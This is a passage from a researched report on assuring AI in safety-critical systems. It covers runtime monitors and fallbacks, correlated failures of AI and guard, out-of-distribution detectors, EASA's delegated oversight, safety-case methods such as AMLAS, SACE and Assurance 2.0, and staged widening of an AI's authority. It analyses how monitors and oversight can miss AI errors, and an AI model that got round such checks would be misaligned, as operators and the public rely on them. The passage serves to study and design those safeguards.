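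Shadow evidence is weaker for a car because the AI's decisions would have changed what happened next. If the AI would have braked but the human driver did not, engineers have to reconstruct how other road users would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad note that such reconstructions depend on the model used and may not be definitive. The AI's mistakes could also put the car in positions that human drivers rarely get into, so the recordings would contain few examples of them.

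The AI eventually has to start making decisions with real consequences. ONR suggests that operators begin with strict controls and relax those that experience shows to be unnecessary, provided the system can fail safely in the meantime. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar scheme for vehicles by Bishop and colleagues, in which each stage of deployment depends on how much failure-free operation can be predicted from the record so far.

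The stages would have to be small at first. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 10,000 uses without a failure give a 50% chance that the next 10,000 will also be free of failures, and a 95% chance for only about the next 530. The people exposed during the early stages bear a risk that nobody has yet measured. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that accepting lower requirements at the start of a system's life is a socio-political decision about acceptable risk, and that nobody should disguise it by stretching the technical evidence.

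## Surrounding the AI with conventional safeguards

If developers can't collect enough evidence that an AI component rarely fails, they can try to show that its failures do no harm. This is the leading proposal for using AI in serious roles. The safety case then rests mainly on conventional equipment around the AI, which engineers know how to specify and test. Summarising research it commissioned, ONR says that AI combined with other technologies can succeed in a wide range of nuclear applications.

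The simplest version makes every possible output harmless. For example, an AI might tune a cooling system while software caps its commands and a mechanical stop keeps a valve from opening too far. If engineers have shown that every setting within those limits is safe, nobody has to check whether the AI chose well. Adelard points out that a random number generator might be just as safe, so the operator still has to show that the AI is worth having. Limits also don't help when the danger is a false output. The weld reader can do little more than pass or reject a weld, and limiting its output can't make it safe to pass a defective one.

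### A monitor and a simple fallback

If some outputs are dangerous, another device has to recognise them and take over. One common design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that operators could upgrade control software while it was running. It pairs a complex controller that nobody fully trusts with a simple one that engineers have verified, and a runtime monitor switches between them. In a driverless vehicle in a goods yard, it could work like this:

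1. The AI interprets the camera images and proposes a speed and direction.
2. The monitor measures the vehicle's speed and uses a laser scanner to find the distance to the nearest object ahead.
3. It calculates whether the vehicle could still stop in time if the AI did the worst thing possible before the monitor could act.
4. If so, the AI's command goes through. If not, the fallback controller applies the brakes.
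5. The AI regains control once the path is clear.

Suppose the vehicle is moving at 5 metres a second, its brakes slow it by 3 metres a second every second, and half a second passes between the monitor's measurement and the start of braking. In that time the AI could accelerate the vehicle to 6 metres a second. The vehicle would cover 2.75 metres before braking and another 6 metres while stopping, so the monitor has to act when an object is 8.75 metres away. At 10 metres a second, the distance grows to about 25 metres. Engineers can write this rule down, trace it to the hazard of a collision and test it without knowing how the AI makes its choices.

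The fallback is easy to build here because stopping is much simpler than driving. Adelard thinks a conventional system is unlikely to be able to take over most AI tasks, so the monitor would probably have to hand over to a person, which brings back the problems of attention and reaction time.

### Why failure rates may not multiply

Suppose an AI is wrong on one demand in 100, and a guard that should stop its errors misses one dangerous situation in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both fail on one demand in 100,000, which is rare enough for integrity level 4. But if the guard instead misses a tenth of the situations the AI gets wrong, both fail on one demand in 1,000.

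| Share of the AI's errors that the guard misses | Demands on which both fail |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

The guard's overall miss rate can be one in 1,000 in every row. In the bottom row, all its misses coincide with the AI's errors, so the pair fails as often as the guard would alone. An ordinary test of the guard cannot show which row applies. As with a human checker, demonstrating independence directly would cancel the reduction in testing, because the AI would have to handle about 300,000 demands to make enough errors.

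Some demands may be hard for both devices, as faint cracks are for both radiographers and AI. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and two devices each fail on half of the hard demands and on 0.5% of the rest. Each device fails on about 1% of all demands, so independence would predict a joint failure on one in 10,000. But both fail on a quarter of the hard demands, so they fail together on about one in 400. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs that different people had written to one specification also failed together far more often than independence predicted.

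Repeating a measurement with the same AI provides even less protection. In ONR's sludge proposal, the target is for the AI to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly. If it were wrong about 10% of drops independently, it would miss this target in only 2.8% of sets of three. But the errors may not be independent, because a dirty camera lens could make it wrong about all three drops.

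A second channel is more likely to fail in different cases from the first if it relies on different physics. For welds, this could be ultrasonic inspection, which sends sound through the metal and can find cracks that X-rays miss because of their angle to the beam. The two methods would still share some failures, for example if both sets of records were labelled with the wrong weld.

Rushby's slides *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* (about 2018) describe a way to avoid assuming that the AI and its monitor fail independently. Assessors estimate the probability that the monitor has no faults at all, rather than how often it fails. This is realistic only if the monitor is simple and has explicit requirements. The system's failure rate is then at most the AI's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor is faulty. If the AI is wrong once in 100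 demands and assessors are 99% sure that the monitor is fault-free, the system fails at most once in 10,000 demands.

The calculation holds even if the AI and the monitor fail at the same time, because it assumes that a faulty monitor misses every error the AI makes. But "fault-free" has to cover the monitor's sensors and requirements as well as its code, so a perfectly programmed monitor with a fogged laser scanner would not qualify.

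### Setting the operating envelope

Adelard describes a safe region, where the system as a whole does no harm, and an effective region, where tests have shown that the AI does its job well. The operating envelope, meaning the conditions the operator expects in normal use, should lie inside both. The yard vehicle could be safe but ineffective in thick fog, where it would keep stopping. On a clear day, it could be effective but unsafe if it were going too fast to stop.

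Some limits are easy to measure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines conditions for an automated valet parking system by light level, visibility in fog, rainfall and speed. It then refines the limits with decision trees, a simple form of machine learning, fitted to simulation results. The refined limits also need checking, because one published rule excludes any speed above about 44 km/h while another allows speeds above about 57 km/h in the same light and fog.

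It is much harder to measure whether an image is suitable for the AI. A program can calculate the average brightness of a weld film, but there is no simple measure of whether the film shows a crack clearly enough. Operators can make monitoring easier by changing the surroundings, for example by installing lights in the yard. They could also restrict the AI to inputs they have already tested it on, but Adelard notes that this would lose much of the benefit of a system that can handle new cases.

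A monitor can also watch the AI's confidence scores. Adelard warns against treating these scores as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations, because a score of 99% does not mean that the AI is right 99 times out of 100.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

AI components are more likely to fail on inputs unlike those in their training data. Engineers try to catch these inputs with out-of-distribution detection. Some detectors check the AI's outputs and internal values for signs of uncertainty, while others measure how far an input is from the training examples.

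*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) shows why checking the declared domain is not enough. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the AI may have seen too few examples to learn it. The AI may also have failed to learn a sign that appeared often in the training data, because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A detector that compares images with the training data has a good chance of flagging the Chinese sign, but may not react to the common sign that the AI failed to learn.

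Detectors work much better on very unfamiliar inputs than on slightly unfamiliar ones. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a method on a network trained to recognise 1,000 types of object. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the method correctly identified the unfamiliar one about 97% of the time when it was very different from the training images, but only about 81% of the time when it resembled them. Guessing would give 50%. The second figure is more relevant to the weld reader, because a radiograph showing an unusual crack still looks much like any other radiograph.

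Even a better detector would raise many false alarms, because unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose ten of a plant's 1,000 films are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. It flags nine of the unfamiliar films, misses the tenth, and also flags about 50 familiar ones. A radiographer could easily read the 59 flagged films, but a vehicle that braked for 5% of its camera images would hardly move.

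Rushby also suggests checking whether the AI's answers change plausibly over time. If a car's camera reports a stop sign, then a birdcage, then a stop sign again, something is wrong. Rushby had no evidence at the time that such input checks would work. Adelard concludes that developers should not rely heavily on monitors to catch unfamiliar inputs, and should make the AI itself more robust and analyse what would happen if it failed on such inputs.

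### When there is no safe state

A monitor with a fallback protects people only if there is a safe state to fall back to, the monitor can recognise danger without relying on the perception it is checking, and the monitor does not stop the system so often that the system becomes useless.

A driverless tractor, such as the one Oxa has had certified, can stop in a yard and wait for help, but an aircraft in flight can't. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Rushby argues that automation with this much responsibility must keep working when conditions become difficult. The autopilot could at least have held pitch and thrust steady, as pilots learn to do. However, such a last-resort mode is outside standard certification practice, and it could be dangerous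 if it activated by accident.

Even for a vehicle on the ground, the right fallback depends on the situation. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but in October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a woman about six metres by doing so. Another car had knocked her into the robotaxi's path, and the robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi then pulled over to get out of traffic.

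Medical diagnosis often has no safe default either. If an AI wrongly reports "no disease", the patient may go without needed treatment, but treating everyone would harm healthy people. The closest thing to a safe state is referring doubtful cases to a doctor, but then the doctor is the safeguard, and the monitor still has to identify those cases.

### Recognising danger independently

In the valet parking system that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance describe, an emergency brake acts when the AI's object detector reports an obstacle within a critical distance. The brake may help if the planning software chooses a bad path, but it won't act if the detector overlooks a pedestrian.

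A better monitor would detect obstacles itself. Rushby suggests that it could use the AI's sensors but interpret their data more simply, preferably without machine learning. The monitor for a lane-keeping system, for example, would only have to check that nothing is in the way, not work out where the lane is. Rushby is confident that such monitors would have prevented the fatal Uber crash in Tempe and two fatal Tesla crashes. This is plausible for the Uber crash because the car's sensors detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, several seconds before the impact, but a monitor would have had to treat her as an obstacle without first classifying her.

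This approach is much less useful for the weld reader. A conventional program can check that a film is dark enough and shows the thin reference wires that inspectors place beside a weld to test image quality. But it can't check whether the AI has missed a crack, because a program that could do that reliably would make the AI unnecessary. Monitors are therefore far more suitable for an AI that controls something, where danger shows up as a distance, pressure or temperature, than for one whose job is to recognise the danger.

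An AI's answer is sometimes much easier to check than to find. In an example from Adelard, an AI designs a component and conventional software tests each design. The AI could produce 99 bad designs for every good one and still be useful, provided the software reliably rejected the bad ones.

### The cost of false alarms

A monitor on the yard vehicle that checks for danger ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the vehicle stops needlessly about 29 times a shift. The false alarm rate would have to be one in a million to reduce this to about one needless stop every three or four shifts.

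Engineers could require three alarms in a row before the vehicle brakes. This would filter out momentary noise but delay braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 5 metres a second would travel another metre. They would have to allow for that extra metre in the stopping distance or accept a greater risk of collision.

Uber faced a similar choice. Its developers worried that false alarms would make the test car brake or swerve violently, so they programmed it to wait one second after detecting an emergency before responding. They also disabled the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving. When the software finally detected an imminent collision with Herzberg, the delay used up most of the remaining time.

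False alarms can be dangerous. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, and Adelard warns that an AI with many false positives can stress other plant systems and their operators. A safety case for a monitor therefore needs evidence of how often the monitor intervenes needlessly as well as how often it misses danger.

### ONR's waste sorter

ONR's waste-sorting case comes close to meeting all three conditions. The AI looks for items of intermediate-level waste among less radioactive waste. The gamma detector that checks its selections does not depend on what the items look like, so it provides real diversity. The case also has a safe state, since operators can treat any doubtful item as intermediate-level waste. False alarms then mainly take up extra storage space.

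As before, the weakness is that the detector never scans the items the AI overlooks. Suppose a batch has 1,000 items, of which 50 are intermediate-level waste. The AI currently detects about 80% of such items, so it would find 40 and overlook ten. Even a perfect detector would leave those ten in the wrong category. If the operator also scanned everything the AI left behind, using a detector that missed 1% of intermediate-level items, only about one would get through in every ten batches.

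This calculation again assumes independence, here that the camera and the detector miss items independently, but an item underneath a piece of metal could be hidden from the camera and partly shielded from the detector. The operator would also have to show that scanning everything was still faster than manual sorting. ONR reports an estimate by Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority that autonomous sorting could save more than £400 million in storage and disposal costs.

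With the extra scan, the safety case would depend mostly on the detector, and the AI would mainly provide speed. That is a sensible use of an AI that misses one item in five, but an approval would provide little evidence about whether the AI could be trusted without the detector.

### Adelard's four deployment categories

Adelard's 2026 route map for ONR divides AI systems into four categories according to how much their failures matter and how well other equipment can contain them.

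| Category | Why the risk might be acceptable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | The AI cannot interfere with safety functions | Predicting when parts need maintenance |
| Safety-related and bounded | Conventional limits and monitors contain its failures | An AI that trips a system, with a conventional backup |
| Safety-related and hard to bound | The consequences are low enough, for example because there is a safe state | An autonomous AI whose decisions a simpler model can veto |
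| Safety-critical but constrained | The AI removes more risk than it adds, and the remaining risk is ALARP | Adelard names no application |

Adelard's two risk tables, discussed earlier, support these categories. One rates AI by its autonomy, and the other by the effect of a failure and how easily monitors or people could detect it. The second rates a failure as high only if it is both significant and undetectable.

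In the second table, adding a monitor can make failures detectable, while adding an independent backup can reduce their effect. But the table omits how often failures happen, which Adelard says may be hard to determine. It also rates failures only as detectable or not, so a monitor that catches most failures could get the same rating as one that catches nearly all of them. In the earlier calculation, that difference changed the system's failure rate by a factor of 100.

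An AI in the lowest risk category can still affect safety. Adelard classes maintenance prediction as minimal risk, but in the three nuclear regulators' turbine example, poor maintenance advice put extra demands on the reactor's protection system. Adelard therefore requires the developer to show that the AI does not interfere with safety functions.

An AI that decides alone fits best in the third category, where nobody can fully monitor its behaviour but its mistakes are tolerable. Adelard's example of a suitable constraint for safety-critical AI is a ban on full autonomy without effective human supervision. Adelard also warns that constraints could become so strict that the AI has no advantage over conventional equipment. The route map therefore gives little support to an AI that decides alone when its mistakes could be disastrous.

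### EASA's remote and delegated oversight

Aviation regulators have to consider AI that works without a supervisor on board. According to mefby, EASA's draft concept paper on Level 3, open for comment until August 2026, contains two approaches. One is remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only when the system alerts them, and the other is delegated oversight, in which an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a watchful human. EASA intends both to meet the EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight.

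A remote overseer, like the drone operator who waits for an alert, never hears about errors that nothing detects. If an independent monitor raises the alert, the safety argument relies on the monitor as well as the person.

Delegated oversight can work when engineers can define the danger precisely. Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with a system that compares the aircraft's projected path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness or become disoriented. The system supervises a human pilot, but it could protect an aircraft flown by AI from the same hazard because its response does not depend on why the aircraft is heading for the ground.

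Other errors are harder to define. An AI might misunderstand an instruction from air traffic control or choose an unsuitable airport in an emergency. To recognise these mistakes, the oversight system would need much of the understanding that EASA expects from a human supervisor. If its developers used machine learning to provide that understanding, they would need a second safety case with the same difficulties as the first, and evidence that the two systems do not fail together.

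Aviation's reliability targets make this especially difficult. Suppose that once in every 10,000 flight hours, an AI makes an error that would be catastrophic if nothing stopped it. To meet the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the oversight system could miss no more than one in 100,000 of these errors. Testing this directly would take about 300,000 errors, or three billion flight hours, as many as testing a single system against the same target. With Rushby's method, 99% confidence that the oversight system was fault-free would support a limit of one catastrophic failure in a million hours, which is 1,000 times the target rate.

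Delegated oversight therefore solves the problem for hazards that a simple, independent system can recognise, such as flying into the ground. For errors of judgment, it mostly moves the problem from the AI to the system that oversees it. Oversight may still be easier, since the overseer only has to reject dangerous actions rather than find the best one, but its developer would have to show that it rejects them reliably.

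## Safety arguments built for machine learning

Safeguards lower the reliability that an AI component needs, but its developer still has to argue that the component is reliable enough. Standards such as IEC 61508 spare developers of conventional software part of this work by listing recommended methods for each integrity level. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain why similar lists for AI would be hard to write. The standards don't measure how well the existing methods work against software faults, so a committee could not pick AI methods that work equally well. Even after many of the usual precautions, classifiers for common tasks also err on between one input in ten and one in 1,000, while integrity level 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Adler and Klaes therefore want developers to argue each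 case individually, and several groups have published methods for doing so.

### AMLAS: from the hazard to the trained model

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages and provide a template argument for each, with blanks for the developer to fill in. One of their examples is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing:

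1. **Scope.** Safety engineers start from the hazard of hitting someone and decide what the detector must contribute. When the car is 50 metres away, the detector must identify people on or close to the crossing in their correct position. This requirement can be looser if another sensor also looks for people.
2. **Requirements.** The engineers turn this into quantities they can measure on a model, such as an accuracy of at least 0.93 and a position within five pixels of the true one, whatever the person's pose and in all the declared lighting conditions.
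3. **Data.** They specify what the images must contain, then collect separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification.
4. **Training.** The developers train candidate models, choose one and record their reasons.
5. **Verification.** Testers use images that had no influence on the training. They may also prove some properties mathematically.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the car, test it again on the real hardware and monitor whether their assumptions still hold.

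EASA's W-shaped process includes much of the same work as AMLAS, but AMLAS adds a written argument at each stage for why the work supports the safety claim.

A requirement most easily loses its meaning in the second stage. If "accuracy" means the share of images the model judges correctly, and only 5% of the images show a person, a detector that never reports a person scores 0.95 and passes. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure for reasons like this.

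*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a detector must find any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. The paper translates this requirement into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes. But a detector that made no other mistakes could score 0.90 while missing one sign in ten. The developer therefore has to show separately that a detector with the required score also meets the original requirement. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise measures as an open question.

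The data stage can change the result just as much. Hawkins and colleagues cite a case in which the same model for detecting eye disease made 30% fewer errors once three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote.

### A fragment for a pedestrian detector

The following fragment uses the requirements from the crossing example. The other details are illustrative.

| Part | Content |
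|---|---|
| Claim | At 50 metres from a crossing, the detector identifies people on or close to it well enough for the car to stop. |
| Context | Roads with a limit of 30 miles an hour, in daylight or under street lights, with a stated camera and image size. |
| Assumption | The car's engineers derived the 50-metre requirement correctly. |
| Argument | The claim follows if the model meets the measurable requirements and those requirements capture what the claim intends. |
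| Subclaim: detection | The model finds at least 93% of the people in the verification images. Evidence: test results. |
| Subclaim: position | It places them within five pixels of their true position. Evidence: comparison with positions that people marked by hand. |
| Subclaim: robustness | Both results hold for every declared pose and type of lighting. Evidence: separate results for each. |
| Subclaim: intent | A car whose detector only just meets these requirements still stops in time. Evidence: expert review and simulation. |

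The last subclaim is the hardest to support, because a test result of 93% doesn't show whether the 7% of misses are independent. The car receives many images of each person. If the misses were independent, the detector would miss the same person in three consecutive images only about once in 2,900 times. But if most of the misses were wheelchair users whom the model never recognises, the car would miss those people in every image.

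The distance covered by the five-pixel limit depends on the camera's field of view, the image width and how far away the person is. For a camera with a 60-degree view and images 1,920 pixels wide, five pixels cover about 15 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres. If the software first shrinks the image to 640 pixels wide, they cover about 45 centimetres, and with an error that large the software could place someone on the kerb when they have stepped into the road.

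In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present a complete AMLAS case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a simulator. They believe it was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who had not developed it. Even for a deliberately minimal set of driving conditions, the case needed 34 separate items of evidence and documentation. They also found that simulated data were especially weak as negative examples, meaning images of things that are not pedestrians. A simulator contains only the objects its makers put in, so testing in one cannot cover everything on a real street that might make the car brake needlessly.

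### The system around the model

AMLAS takes the requirement for the detector as given. The York researchers' companion method, SACE, covers the work that produces that requirement. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages, from the operating context to the verification of the whole system.

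SACE requires engineers to analyse the system's decisions as well as its breakdowns. At each decision, they compare the real situation with the system's representation of it. If someone is on a pedestrian crossing but a self-driving car registers it as empty, driving on is dangerous even though every part is working as designed. The engineers then write rules for the system's behaviour that prevent such outcomes.

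The SACE argument also has a separate branch for operation outside the declared conditions. For example, the developer of a car that cannot drive in snow has to show that the car recognises snow, handles the transition and then follows a strategy that keeps the risk as low as possible. However, SACE assumes that someone has defined "sufficiently safe", and it leaves law and ethics to other guidance.

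The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument of Habli and colleagues covers that missing judgment. It uses SACE for the argument about the system and AMLAS for the argument about a purpose-built model. Its ethical argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy, fairness and people's control over their own lives, and explains why those affected, or their representatives, could accept the trade-offs. For a weld reader that works alone, the plant's builder would receive most of the savings while workers and neighbours carried the risk of a leak. The developer would have to justify that distribution as well as the miss rate, and BIG gives no formula for deciding whether the distribution is acceptable.

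BIG includes a separate argument for general-purpose models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a supplier may update such a model outside the control of the company that uses it, so the version in service may differ from the one in the safety case. They propose linking the claims to live measurements so that the case changes with the model. Their case study is a government system that evaluates tenders, which is a much less demanding test than a system that poses a physical hazard.

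Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, manufacturers must write a safety case but can choose their own design and methods. The standard has no numerical pass mark and consists largely of prompts about hazards, operating conditions, road users, maintenance and past mistakes. Philip Koopman, its main author, sums up the approach as "Did you think of that?" Manufacturers must address some of the prompts and can set others aside with a good reason.

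Prompts can help developers catch omissions that no test reveals. A prompt about repairs and modifications could have helped the weld reader's developer include repaired welds in the declared domain. But the lists contain only what somebody has already encountered or imagined, and a manufacturer can give a shallow answer to every prompt.

### Trials of the methods

Researchers have tried these methods on several systems, but none of the four trials below was an application for approval. Two involved the British nuclear regulators, who discussed the arguments without deciding on them. The other two, like SMIRK, were academic exercises in simulators.

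**A robotic glovebox.** A glovebox is a sealed container in which people handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) considers a version in which AI would direct two robot arms to identify, cut, clean and package samples. The glovebox and arms were real, but the AI was hypothetical. The team chose SACE over UL 4600 partly because they wanted a method that wasn't biased toward a particular industry.

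The team limited the analysis to four tasks before looking for hazards, because the glovebox had too many potential uses to cover them all. In one hazardous scenario, an arm carrying an object moves towards its mounting frame and does not stop, which could break the glovebox's containment. The team therefore required the arm to keep a safe distance from the frame. The project was about 40% complete when they published, and they had not reached the stages that require evidence about a trained model.

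The evidence was already thin when the team identified hazards. SACE gave them no way to check that they had considered every relevant condition, so they relied on peer review. That check would be much harder for a public street than for their sealed box, which had controlled lighting and pressure. The team estimated that the AI safety case would roughly double the time spent on safety assurance. They also found many decisions for which simple pre-programmed behaviour could replace the AI, which may be their most useful result.

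The glovebox was also one of two cases in the 2023 sandbox described in ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*. Regulators, operators and other specialists examined mock safety cases that Adelard had drafted. They concluded that nobody could currently put a reliability figure on an AI component, and that trying to do so might encourage the wrong behaviour. Where a failure could have significant consequences, they advised assuming that the AI's probability of failure is 1.

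For the glovebox, this led to containment strong enough to withstand any force a faulty arm could exert. The safety argument then depends on the strength of the walls, which engineers know how to calculate.

The same assumption is much harder to accommodate in the other case, an AI that helps decide which parts of a plant need inspection. If the AI wrongly advises against inspecting a component, no physical barrier limits the consequences. For the components most important to safety, ONR considered it difficult to use machine learning as a primary argument. The report says its findings are not formal regulatory positions.

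**Learning by trial and error.** In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from rewards. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted AMLAS to this method as AMLAS-RL. Because the system generates its own data as it acts, AMLAS-RL replaces the fixed sets of images with plans for training and testing. They tried it on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in unsafe zones.

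| Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle had also passed the developers' own tests, but the targeted test by a separate verification team exposed the weakness. Imrie and colleagues advised returning to an earlier stage, which is how the method is meant to work.

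Even the successful results support less than they appear to. The vehicle would have had to succeed in about 64% of the 500 missions to show with 95% confidence that it reaches its goal more than 60% of the time. The time limit is also meant to apply to every mission, but the test measured an average. A vehicle that averages 15.5 steps may exceed 20 on many missions.

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues studied driving models that combine vision, language and action, so that a passenger can tell the car what to do (*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, 2026). They wrote one argument template for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones. A developer needs both because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. They applied the templates to SimLingo, a research model, in nine driving situations such as changing lanes and reversing.

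Whether an instruction is safe depends on the situation. "Reverse" may be harmless on an empty road and deadly if a child is standing behind the car. The developer therefore needs evidence about combinations of instructions and situations, and somebody has to decide which combinations are dangerous. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work. Their procedure also draws evidence from the system's existing documents, which makes it easier to find support for a claim than to discover that it is false.

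### Objections to safety cases

A template can make an argument look complete when its evidence is weak, as with the averages in the AMLAS-RL trial. The York methods partly address this problem by marking where the developer must add a separate argument for confidence, for example that the test images are representative. That argument also needs evidence, and Paterson and colleagues list how to justify data requirements as an open question. The structure helps a reviewer find weak points, but the reviewer must still be willing to reject the case.

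Another objection is that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The standard example is the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, probably after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the main dangers. It left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a formality.

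Haddon-Cave blamed how people had produced the Nimrod's safety case and recommended reforming the practice, not abandoning it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further and argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. People could become complacent about an AI with a good record as an adviser, as they did about the Nimrod after 30 years of flying, especially if people had quietly corrected the AI's mistakes.

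Critics also point to the lack of evidence that safety cases reduce harm. According to Habli and colleagues, industries adopt them because they seem sensible. The lack of evidence is understandable, because major accidents are too rare for an easy comparison and governments often introduced safety cases together with other reforms. The alternative is to follow the lists of methods in existing standards, but Adler and Klaes found no measure of effectiveness behind those lists either. The missing evidence matters more for AI because conventional engineers can also rely on decades of proven practice if their written argument is poor.

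### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0 in 2020, partly to counter confirmation bias. Under this method, the people writing a safety case have to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong. They record each defeater in the safety case and investigate it, then refute it, change the system or the claim, or accept what remains as a stated risk. The defeaters stay in the record, so a later reviewer can see which doubts the writers considered and how they answered them.

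In the pedestrian fragment, one defeater would be "the model may consistently miss wheelchair users". The developer could test the model on several hundred images of wheelchair users and retrain it if necessary. Another would be "the model's misses in consecutive images are not independent". This casts doubt on the inference from the 93% result to the claim that the car will stop, and testing on more images of the same kind would not remove that doubt.

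Assurance 2.0 also has a stricter test for evidence, which compares how likely a result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. A weld reader that detects 95% of defects would find all 29 defects in a test about 23% of the time, while one that detects 80% would do so only about 0.15% of the time. Finding all 29 is therefore strong evidence that the reader's detection rate is closer to 95% than to 80%. But if none of the 29 defects was in a repaired weld, a reader that fails on repaired welds would be just as likely to pass as one that handles them well, so the test provides no evidence for a claim about repaired welds.

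Work on the safety case can stop when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. This standard is demanding, but it depends on somebody thinking of the doubt. An independent team is more likely to do so than the developers. Yu and colleagues also cite several attempts to find defeaters with language models. Such a model might well suggest wheelchair users, but nobody could prove that its list was complete. Finding defeaters also does not supply missing data. If the developer needs 30,000 test defects and has 300, an honest developer will record a doubt in the Assurance 2.0 case and be unable to remove it.

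### Widening authority in stages

An operator cannot gain experience of an AI working alone until it lets the AI do so, but granting full authority at once would expose people to an unknown risk. The usual answer is to begin where mistakes do little harm and extend the AI's authority as evidence accumulates. In the 2023 sandbox, ONR and the Environment Agency recommended such a phased approach, which would take account of how much authority the AI has, how serious its failures could be and whether it continues to learn. Changing only one of these at a time makes it easier to find the cause of any new problem.

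For the weld reader, the steps might look like this:

| What the AI does | What must hold before this step |
|---|---|
| Reads every film after a radiographer has recorded an independent reading | The AI cannot change the radiographer's record, and experts settle disagreements. |
| Clears films alone for welds whose failure would do little harm | The earlier results support the required miss rate for these welds, and a new hazard analysis covers the AI as sole reader. |
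| Clears films alone for more important welds that have other protection | The results support a stricter miss rate, and the other protection does not depend on the AI. |
| Acts as the only protection against a serious failure | The evidence about the AI supports the whole safety target. |

At every step, the evidence has to concern the model that will be used and the welds it will read. The sandbox participants advised assuming that existing training data are inadequate for a new use until shown otherwise. They also wanted a hazard analysis for each way of deploying the AI. Experience with a tool that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer supports this advice. According to Paterson and colleagues, its use revealed that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the original analysis had missed.

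The operator must also be able to go back a step, which means deciding in advance which results would trigger this and keeping enough practised radiographers to take over. Going back may become harder if the AI performs well. The sandbox participants wanted staff to distrust the AI at first, but expected that operators might eventually have to justify overruling it. Radiographers would then be a weaker safeguard, because they would need a good reason to disagree.

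Evidence also accumulates more slowly as the AI gains authority, because people check less of its work. Suppose each plant's films contain 20 defects and the operator wants to show a miss rate below 1%. When radiographers and experts establish the right answer for every film, this takes about 300 defects, or 15 plants. If radiographers read only one in ten of the films the AI clears, nine out of ten misses stay hidden, and showing the same miss rate takes about 3,000 defects, or 150 plants. The operator should therefore collect as much evidence as possible for the later steps before reducing the checks.

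Staging can plausibly take the weld reader as far as the third step, where other protection limits the harm. For a target of one missed defect in 10,000, the last step would need about 30,000 test defects, more than any realistic series of earlier steps would produce.

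## The argument that the AI is safer than the person it replaces

The last stage of the weld example has a target of one missed defect in 10,000, which no radiographer meets either. A developer could therefore argue that the AI only has to do better than the person it replaces. In its simplest form, this comparative argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Society already accepts the risk from a person who does this task.
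2. The AI does the same task at a lower risk.
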